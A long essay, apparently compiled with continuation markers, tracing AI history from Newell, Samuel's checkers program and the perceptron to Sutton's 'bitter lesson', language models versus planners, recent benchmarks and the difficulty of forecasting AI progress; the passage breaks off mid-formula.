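Nobody in this debate argued that learning was unimportant. Newell thought that the choice between symbols and continuous quantities came first and shaped everything else, since each suits certain tasks. He also suspected that researchers often adopt an approach before finding reasons for it. AI researchers did look down on recognition, which seemed shallow next to proving theorems. Their opponents replied that reasoning was easy and that the hard part was what people share with animals. Newell called this a myth, but it has held up fairly well. MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs decades before any program could reliably identify what was in a photograph.

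AI researchers returned to visual recognition in the mid-1960s, when Lawrence Roberts wrote a program that recognized solid shapes such as blocks and wedges. The program reasoned from models of the shapes that Roberts had supplied, rather than learning them.

Newell, who had taken sides himself, warned that his list of disputes should be "soaked in a barrel of brine". *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a citation study by the sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, found two largely separate communities, with the symbolic one dominant from roughly the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. This fits Newell's date of 1965. Citations can show who was influential and when, but they are much weaker evidence about why the communities separated.

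The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked AI for years, and Newell's essay dismisses his main objection as a "nonissue" for the field. Yet Dreyfus (1991), in *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, describes much the same two camps. Because he and Newell were opponents, their agreement makes it likely that the split happened. They differ on its cause. Dreyfus traces the symbolic camp to a philosophical tradition that ends with Wittgenstein, and the other to the neuroscience of Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 how a mass of neurons might learn.

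Research on learning continued elsewhere. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) describes a tradition in which engineers chose a system's structure and used statistical procedures to tune its parameters. People train neural networks in a similar way today, though the networks are far larger than those earlier systems.

### Samuel's checkers program

The best early learning program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, came from neither camp. Samuel, an electrical engineer, recalls in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983) that the University of Illinois had only $110,000 to build a computer. He planned to have a program beat the winner of a checkers championship in a nearby town, then use the publicity to ask for more money. He wrote it for a computer that still did not exist nearly two years later, when he left for IBM. IBM disliked its engineers playing checkers on company time.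 Samuel added a learning feature partly to make the project respectable, and ran the program at night on computers waiting to be tested, once on four at the same time.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent would also play well. Samuel's 1959 paper describes two ways the program learned.

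The first was *rote learning*. The program stored positions together with the scores it had found by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score also came from looking three moves ahead, it in effect saw six moves ahead while searching only three. In Dietterich's terms, this is a gain in efficiency.

The second, *learning by generalization*, changed the weights. If a position scores 4 when the program adds up its features directly, but 10 when it looks ahead, the direct score was probably too low. So the program gave more weight to features that had favoured its side and less to those that had counted against it. Its own deeper search supplied these corrections, so it had no teacher. Samuel kept the weight on pieces fixed, because a program that could change every weight might make its scores agree by rating all positions the same. The program used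 16 of his 38 listed features at a time and replaced the least useful ones. One copy of the program learned while it played against another that did not, and when the learner won, the other copied its weights.

In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell counts Samuel's checkers program as one of the two seminal events in the field in the 1950s. According to Samuel's 1959 paper, the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of play, but Samuel was not a strong player. In 1962 the program won a much-publicized game against Robert Nealey, a good player but not a master, and in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title.

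The next version, described in 1967, learned from the games of experts. The obituary *Arthur Samuel* explains that checkers players have many volumes of annotated games that distinguish good moves from bad ones. Samuel also replaced the weighted sum with tables that could account for combinations of features. He reported that the tables worked much better, but the program still could not beat masters.

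Scott noticed that when the earlier version practised against weak opponents, it got worse at playing strong ones. He concluded that its weights were a model of how the opponent plays. Its practice had taught it how to beat weak players.

Samuel's checkers program could do only one task, but it learned how much each feature mattered, whereas people had to rank GPS's differences. Neither program could invent its own terms for describing a problem. Samuel, for example, had chosen the 38 features himself.

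### How the perceptron learned

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that would need less preparation. His *perceptron* began as a simulation on an IBM 704 and was then built as a machine, the Mark I. The press greeted it with wild predictions in 1958. The Mark I had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, randomly wired to 512 intermediate units, each of which switched on for certain patterns of light. The intermediate units fed the output units through adjustable weights, the only part of the machine that could learn, and electric motors turned the dials that set these weights.

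A tiny version has two lamps, A and B, each with a weight. The machine adds up the weights of the lit lamps and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. When it wrongly says no, it adds 1 to the weight of every lit lamp and lowers the threshold by 1. When it wrongly says yes, it does the reverse. Here it learns to answer whether at least one lamp is lit, starting with both weights and the threshold at 0:

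| Lit | Sum | Threshold | Answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | No (wrong) | B's weight becomes 1, threshold −1 |
| A | 0 | −1 | Yes | None |
| Both | 1 | −1 | Yes | None |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | Yes (wrong) | Threshold becomes 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | Yes | None |
| A | 0 | 0 | No (wrong) | A's weight becomes 1, threshold −1 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | Yes | None |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | Yes (wrong) | Threshold becomes 0 |

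After four corrections both weights are 1, the threshold is 0 and every answer is right. Nobody told the machine what the question was, only when it had answered wrongly. Rosenblatt and others proved that whenever some setting of the weights gives the right answer to every example, the procedure will find such a setting after a limited number of corrections. GPS had no comparable guarantee until 1969, when Ernst gave conditions under which it would succeed, and those depended on somebody having chosen good differences.

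### What *Perceptrons* proved

The guarantee does not help if no such setting exists. Suppose the machine must answer whether *exactly one* of two lamps is lit. Either lamp alone must produce a yes, so each weight must be above the threshold, and their sum must be above twice the threshold. With no lamps lit, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so the threshold cannot be negative. Twice the threshold is therefore at least as large as the threshold, so when both lamps are lit, the sum is above the threshold and the machine wrongly answers yes.

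This example is easy to get around, although people often summarize Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) with it as if it had been fatal. The machine answers correctly if it has an additional intermediate unit that switches on only when both lamps are lit and has a weight of −2. Rosenblatt's machine had 512 intermediate units, so it might well have had a suitable one.

Minsky and Papert proved a more serious limitation, which worsens as the grid grows. To tell whether the number of lit points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit connected to every point in the grid, which for the Mark I means all 400. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units connected to more points as the grid gets larger. So a perceptron cannot determine such properties by adding up evidence from small patches, however long it trains. In some cases the weights must also become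 enormous. These theorems are correct, and they gave the field a precise account of what a simple learning machine cannot do.

Minsky and Papert's results apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network whose intermediate units also learn can develop the units it needs, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending the perceptron to many layers was, in their intuitive judgment, "sterile", and that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*, which works backwards through the layers to determine how much each weight contributed to an error. Their networks learned small versions of the odd-number problem. But backpropagation has no guarantee as strong as the perceptron's, and Minsky and Papert were right about that.

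Minsky and Papert's book came too late to be the main reason AI abandoned learning, though it is a popular explanation. By Newell's dating, the split between the fields was complete four years before it was published. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, also found that work on neural networks was already declining before 1969, although Minsky and Papert's results had circulated for some years by then. The book's main effect was probably to prolong the split.

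### Simon's case against learning

By 1983 learning was coming back into AI. Newell gives much of the credit to production systems. If a program consists of if-then rules, the obvious way for it to learn is to add a rule, so researchers no longer had to invent a space of programs before they could begin. Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983), in *Machine Learning*, give a more practical reason, which is that AI systems needed more and more knowledge and people found encoding it increasingly difficult.

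That year Simon contributed a deliberately provocative chapter to the new field's first major book. According to Scott, Simon argued that human learning is slow and tedious and that every person has to repeat it, whereas a program's knowledge can be copied to any number of computers at once. So it makes little sense, he argued, to have computers learn as laboriously as people do when somebody could program the knowledge in directly.

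Scott replied that "just programming" a computer may well be harder than having it learn. Experts often cannot explain what they do, as the DENDRAL team had found with their chemist, whereas even a mediocre teacher gets most of a subject across because the students do most of the work themselves. Otherwise, programming a computer to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course. Scott also used the copying argument to support learning. Copying spreads knowledge that some system already has, but only learning creates new knowledge. Once one machine has gone through the tedious process of learning, a thousand others can copy the result.

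This last point seems decisive. The ease of copying justifies spending far more on one machine's learning than anyone would on a person's, because the cost is shared among all the copies. Simon's argument holds where people can already state the knowledge easily. He himself made an exception for systems so complex that nobody could change them by hand, even knowing what they should contain. He wasn't opposed to machine learning, and *Herbert A. Simon*, a list of his articles in Communications of the ACM, includes a later one on its applications.

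### Was it a mistake?

In his 1983 talk to the conference that had turned away pattern recognition, Samuel called learning the central problem of AI and its neglect the chief reason the field had disappointed him. He quoted a remark from the field's own handbook that learning was generally "not noticeable in AI systems", and was embarrassed at how much of the handbook's chapter on learning described his own work from twenty years before. One reason he gave for the neglect was that graduate students did much of the research and chose topics that would get them a degree reasonably quickly, and Newell's double risk would have put such students off.

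But Samuel himself predicted in 1964 that by 1984 computers would be 100 to 1,000 times as fast and would learn from experience. He was right about the speed but, as he admitted, completely wrong about the learning.

In 1960, computers were far too slow for anyone to achieve general intelligence through learning alone. An IBM 704 could do at most about 12,000 additions a second, so Samuel's ten hours of training came to about 430 million operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly 50 quadrillion times as many. A 704 would have needed more than 50 trillion years to do them.

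For narrower tasks the answer is different. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a network that read handwritten digits very accurately. It had about 340,000 connections and trained on 60,000 examples, 20 times each. At about six operations per connection for each example, training took about 2.5 trillion operations, which would have kept a 704 busy for more than six years. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1965, performed about three million operations a second and could have finished in under ten days, though hardly anyone could have afforded that much time on it.

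So by the middle of the 1960s, speed alone did not rule out useful learning on a single narrow task. Researchers had neither a way to train several layers nor 60,000 machine-readable digits, but they could have worked on both. Choosing symbols and search in 1957 was reasonable, since nobody could tell which approach would succeed first, and GPS needed no training data. The decision of 1971 is much harder to defend, because computers were getting faster every year and the main AI conference had just turned away many of the people best placed to find out what the extra speed could do for learning.

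## Rescoring the claim after the bitter lesson

Extra speed turned out to help learning a great deal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, generalized the point in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

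Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats the speed of computers as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge about its subject, and over a project of a few years this works. But soon afterwards much more computation becomes available, and a program that can use it overtakes the one full of knowledge. He argues that the gains from added knowledge level off, and that the knowledge can even block progress because it complicates the program. He named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

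His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computing. The word "ultimately" makes the thesis hard to refute, though, because whenever a program that relies on built-in knowledge is ahead, a supporter can say that its rivals need more time.

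### Two meanings of "general"

Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS general because the same hand-written methods worked on every task. For Sutton, a method is general if it works in many subjects and improves as computation grows. A modern chess engine plays only chess, but it finds better moves as computers get faster. GPS accepted eleven tasks, but a faster computer would not have improved its hand-listed differences, and the combinatorial explosion would soon have used up the extra speed.

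GPS also breaks one of Sutton's rules. He warns against building in "how we think we think", and Newell and Simon derived means-ends analysis from the transcript of one person solving logic problems. The success of the methods Sutton favors is therefore not automatically a success for GPS.

The link with Newell's weak methods is closer. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what had surprised him about the field. Sutton said that search and learning used to count as weak methods and that "the weak methods have just totally won". Newell's 1969 list did not include learning, but it did include hill climbing, which is essentially how people train neural networks. Training changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The landscapes of large networks turned out to be much easier to climb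 than Minsky expected in 1961, when he doubted hill climbing because he thought the landscapes of hard problems were mostly flat.

GPS applied its weak methods to the problem it was solving, whereas training applies hill climbing to the program that will later solve the problem. Samuel and Rosenblatt had already done this on a tiny scale.

### What people built into the chess programs

Around 1980 a machine called Belle won a playoff for the world computer chess title against Chaos, one of the last programs that examined only selected moves. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 history, describes the win as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, an idea AI researchers were still slow to accept.

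Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, took deep search much further. It had 480 special chess chips, and its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about twelve moves deep, counting both players' moves, and it followed forcing lines further.

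But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips scored positions using more than 8,000 features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure. The version that lost the 1996 match to Kasparov had about 6,400. Some of the new features dealt with specific problems from that match and from practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues had decided the search was good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the scoring. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from knowledge. Sutton is right that massive search set Deep Blue apart from its rivals, but his account leaves out a large part of the work.

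AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind announced in December 2017, had no such features. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, a way to encode the board, a neural network and a search procedure. With small changes, it also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives each move a probability. The search then follows lines of play, favoring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and plays the move it has explored most. After games against itself, AlphaZero adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

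Samuel's checkers program had learned from its own search in a similar way, but Samuel had chosen its features. AlphaZero developed its own features over 44 million games of chess against itself, which took nine hours on about 5,000 specialized processors. In a first match of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, it won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind then published the results of a 1,000-game match under better conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

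AlphaZero is probably the closest anyone has come to what the makers of GPS hoped for. The same methods worked on three games, and the program was given little more than each game's rules and learned the rest by itself. But only its training method was general. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, was a general framework for making specialists, since DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. Sutton answered that DeepMind's researchers had not been trying to make one program play them all. The approach also needs a setting in which the program can practise millions of times, which few offices provide.

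The strongest engines now combine hand-written search with learned scoring. In August 2020 the developers of the open-source engine Stockfish added a small neural network to score positions for its *alpha-beta* search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. The hand-written scoring rules remained alongside the network until Stockfish 16.1 dropped them in 2024. The developers had meanwhile begun working with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and this helped improve the network in Stockfish 14. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

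Yet speed still matters, and so does knowledge of chess. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average. The developers also choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs about threats between pieces, and version 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs about pairs of pawns. In the developers' own tests, version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which means winning about 56% of the points in games against it. Stockfish supports Sutton on evaluating positions, where learning replaced rules that people had refined for years, but choosing pawn pairs as an input took some knowledge of chess.

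### Language models against planners

Automated planners descend from GPS, so they are a good standard for comparison. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to newer models, compared language models with planners on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering parcels, and the largest blocks task had 477 blocks. Each language model received a description of the actions and the task in PDDL, the planners' standard notation, with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor.

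The researchers then repeated the test with every name, such as "truck", replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meanings of words.

| Program | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
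| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small and varies a lot between domains. It solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In the blocks tasks it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, the kind of strategy people used to supply to planners by hand.

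Nobody wrote planning methods into these models, and the same network can translate a letter or write a program. They are therefore more general in GPS's sense than the planners are, and the steep improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 fits Sutton's sense of the word too. They may have learned a lot about planning from what people have written. Even with scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure. But when the names were scrambled, it lost only seven tasks in the four domains it never recognized, the same as its net loss in the other four, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

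Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a larger effect of names on much easier tasks, with shortest plans of at most twelve steps. As they renamed more of the terms in a blocks domain, a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. They also trained a program to rank tasks by the length of the plan each needs. On three new domains, its average rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The planners' old method of assuming that actions never delete facts, which solves the three-block problem, reached 0.93 with no training. The hand-written general method clearly won, but the result hardly tests Sutton's lesson, because the trained program had fewer than 500 labelled tasks to learn from.

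A more worrying result for him comes from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. Bigger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, did better on questions about which actions are possible and what they change. They improved little on questions about which situations can be reached and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Such facts are reliable subgoals that can make a search thousands of times smaller, and GPS had no sure way to find them either. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the weakness may not persist at that size or beyond.

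A language model can also leave the searching to another program. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) describes models that write a program for a whole domain, either a set of rules that chooses each action directly or a way of scoring situations for a search to use. The rules were faster on simple problems, while search with the scores solved harder ones. On easy domains, the programs kept up with ordinary planners. Ernst did a similar job for GPS when he worked out the differences for each task.

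### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

These figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys would have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to matter here. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the best early model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

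Astra is a general-purpose model that takes each task in ordinary mathematical language, with no list of operators or differences. But every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check. GPS also needed a definite goal, as does any training procedure that rewards right answers automatically. The result is strong evidence about hard problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about the ill-structured problems of the 1957 speech, such as judging a school system.

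In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the program must work out even the goal. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best score by a program at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported two results from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

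The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Since the model was the same, the other 37 points came from the software around it, which people designed. If those features help with any long task, they are the kind of general method the makers of GPS had in mind. If OpenAI tuned them to games like these, they are closer to built-in knowledge. The scores alone don't show which is the case.

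### Brooks's answer

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. The most celebrated learning systems of the time were networks that label images, and their designers had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, as Sutton acknowledged in his essay. People also chose the networks' structure, planned their training and labelled millions of examples, which Brooks saw as building in knowledge.

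Brooks thought these networks also made mistakes because of what their designers had left out. One network meant for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red.

The network structure he mentioned has since provided a fair test. In 2020 researchers at Google trained a network that cuts a picture into patches and has much less built-in knowledge about images than the older kind. It did worse than the older kind when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. So built-in knowledge helped while data were scarce and then stopped helping, as Sutton's lesson predicts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports something similar for language models trained by reward. The model with 104 billion parameters needed a specially designed reward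 to make it lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own work, while the one with a trillion parameters learned to do both without that reward. This is only one comparison, by a team that already favoured Sutton's view, but it concerns the planning of training, where Brooks thought some of people's ingenuity had gone.

Brooks's points about cost have held up better. He complained that only very large companies could afford to train such networks, and that Moore's law was slowing. The computation behind the largest models has kept growing, but partly because companies spent far more money on chips, whereas Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper. Brooks concluded that researchers should count the total cost of a solution, including the human work. In planning, for example, Scorpion Maidu typically needs seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000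 gigabytes of memory on specialized processors, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Many users can share the cost of training, but each problem a model solves adds a further computing cost.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) raises a newer objection. It accepts the lesson where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but claims that simple methods with built-in knowledge win where conditions change. Chess and mathematics do have fixed rules, so Sutton's best cases may make his thesis look stronger than it is. But the claim that scaling helps only under familiar conditions seems too strong. Scrambled names are an unfamiliar condition, and the drop they caused shrank from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

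### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is not sure that large language models fit *The Bitter Lesson*, though many people cite it as a reason to build ever larger ones. He told Patel that they are in some ways a classic case, because they improve with computation up to the limits of the data on the internet. But they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He cites DeepMind's Go programs as a precedent. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from human games, and AlphaZero was stronger without them.

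He also objects that language models have no goal. A model that learns to continue text learns what a person would probably say next, but it gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say, unlike a chess program, which gets a result at the end of each game. The model also doesn't change when something unexpected happens, so it can't learn on the job the way a new employee does.

Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point. Text would give it sensible first attempts, and rewards could then teach it from experience. He said that models had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like ordinary planning and that programs have to learn about the physical world by acting in it.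 In his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to methods that scale.

So far Patel's approach has worked. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* learned through rewards to check itself, and Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's training for reasoning explains most of its jump in planning. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against the view that such models cannot find out how an unfamiliar world works. But what a model finds out during a game goes into its working text and does not change its connections, so these results do not show the lasting learning that Sutton wants.

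When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once machines could do AI research themselves, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one 70-year period and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Did knowledge win after all?

A large language model seems to be the kind of program that Feigenbaum called for, rich in knowledge even if poor in methods. It learns from a large share of what people have written, by one fairly simple procedure. On this view, the knowledge principle was right about where competence comes from, and Feigenbaum's group was wrong only in thinking that engineers would have to collect the knowledge one rule at a time.

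This is a good argument for the weak form of the principle, that knowledge helps. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 test the strong form, that the reasoning method hardly matters. The model and its knowledge were the same in both, yet changing the harness added 37 points. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is less controlled because their knowledge also differs, but GPT-4.1 already had a great deal of knowledge and solved only 20 planning tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205.

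AlphaZero is a harder case for both sides. It used no human games, so Sutton counts it as a success for methods that don't rely on human knowledge. Feigenbaum could answer that after training it knew more about chess than any person, and played well because of it. Both descriptions are accurate. Sutton and Feigenbaum disagree about whether people should supply the knowledge, and in chess, at least, AlphaZero did better without human help.

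### The 1950s argument, premise by premise

The table scores the four steps of the argument behind GPS in light of these results. It splits the last step into its two claims and adds the assumption about learning that the argument depends on but does not state.

| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem is a search through a space | Right where a program can check the goal, undecided elsewhere | Chess, planning and much of mathematics fit this description. Nobody has defined a space or a goal for most of what people ask of language models, and nobody knows how far the computation inside these models amounts to search. |
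| A few methods, the same for every task, can control that search | Undecided | General planners solve large problems in many subjects, and AlphaZero used one search method for three games. No hand-written set of methods has worked beyond exactly described tasks. Language models go further, but they may contain a great many methods that they learned in training. |
| What differs between tasks fits in a short description | Wrong | It holds for a game with exact rules if the program can practise millions of times. DENDRAL needed detailed rules for each family of compounds. A few sentences are enough for a language model only because it has already learned most of what it needs. |
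| General intelligence is a matter of extending the program | Wrong | Today's most general systems did not grow out of GPS or a program like it. They came from training networks on far more data with far more computation. |
| This will take years rather than generations | Wrong | None of the four predictions for 1967 demonstrably came true on time. Almost seventy years after the speech, researchers still disagree about whether any machine has general intelligence. |
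| Unstated: the program will learn each subject's special rules by itself | Right | AlphaZero and the language models did this. They needed a way to train networks with many layers, and computers that nobody had in 1957. |

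## What it means for a forecast to rest on one key insight

A *single-insight forecast* is a dated prediction that holds only if one idea, already known, is the main thing the technology still lacked. It assumes, often without saying so, that only ordinary work remains. When Simon made his predictions in 1957, he thought heuristic search was the key idea needed for thinking machines and that what remained was to extend the programs. A forecaster can be right that an idea is necessary but wrong that it is the last one needed. In 1957 nobody had a way to train networks with many layers, and Simon's dates did not allow for a gap that large.

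### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, those could do the same to two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached about as many nuclei as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea, but he knew of no element that behaved this way, and his search for one failed.

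In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, unexpectedly found that neutrons split uranium. By the following spring several groups, including Szilard's, had evidence that each split released more than one neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

If Szilard had predicted in 1933 that someone would achieve a nuclear chain reaction within ten years, he would have been right, but partly by luck. The prediction depended on a second discovery, nuclear fission, which came from people working on something else.

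The same prediction in the spring of 1939 would have been a good single-insight forecast. By then physicists had the idea, the element, a measurement of the neutrons and a theory that connected them. They still needed enough pure uranium, enough pure graphite to slow the neutrons down, and an arrangement that let few neutrons escape. They could also measure their progress. The reaction sustains itself when each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next, a ratio of at least 1, and an early test pile in 1941 reached about 0.87. Even so, the work took more than three years and a wartime budget, and a plutonium bomb needed a further idea, crushing the metal with explosives from all sides.

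In 1957, neither Simon nor anyone else had a theory of what would be enough for general intelligence, or a way to measure whether GPS was 87% of the way there or 1%.

### Three other kinds of forecast

Forecasters can extrapolate a measured trend without judging which idea matters. METR, a research organization, measures the longest software tasks, in skilled human time, that AI systems complete at least half the time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, extended METR's trend to 16 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast was too cautious, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) already put one model at 16 hours or more, about the most METR's tasks can measure reliably.

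A new idea can break a trend. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram that came with nuclear weapons at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Trend forecasts can also assume, without saying so, that no new insight is needed. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He had measurements of computer speed, but he assumed that nothing else was missing.

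Another approach is to ask how similar projects fared. A simple version treats every year of AI research as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures, at 1 in n + 2. After 70 failed years, this is 1 in 72 for the next year, and about 22% for the next twenty. The rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, and Tom Davidson's more careful version replaces that assumption. Epoch AI's review of timeline models summarizes his results as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

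A forecast made by comparison depends on which projects count as similar. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were confident because the problems looked like others they had solved. Dreyfus compared AI with its own record of early successes followed by disappointment, and came much closer to the truth, although he was an outsider.

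Finally, someone can claim that an idea is essential without giving a date. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 2012 that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His claim has no deadline to miss, but it would be false if somebody built AI without that understanding. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is also an undated claim, while their predictions for 1967 were single-insight forecasts.

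### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish between predicting developments that need only "grind", meaning hard work and money, and predicting those that need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. For example, video games often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work.

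Insight is much harder to predict. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is stated exactly and lacks only a proof, yet mathematicians seldom guess when one will come. Progress in AI is even harder to predict, because nobody has a list of the missing insights.

Forecasts based on effort are not necessarily more reliable. Armstrong and Sotala accept them only from people who can show that effort is enough, and they note that forecasts of the form "computers will be fast enough by this date, so AI will arrive then" often skip that step. Their example of a convincing case is whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. They add in the 2014 paper that the difference between grind and insight is one of degree.

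A forecaster who relies on a single insight sets a date as a project manager would, by scheduling the remaining work. If an insight is still missing, the date is a guess about when someone will discover it. Guesses of about twenty years were common. Of the 62 expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. They call this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

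### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that a technology still needs n insights, that these arrive at random, one per decade on average, and that nothing else holds it up. "At random" means that the chance is the same every month, however long ago the last insight came, so an insight is never overdue. The number of insights in a given period then follows the *Poisson distribution*, and the wait for the nth one follows the *gamma distribution*. The chance that all n arrive within t years is

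```
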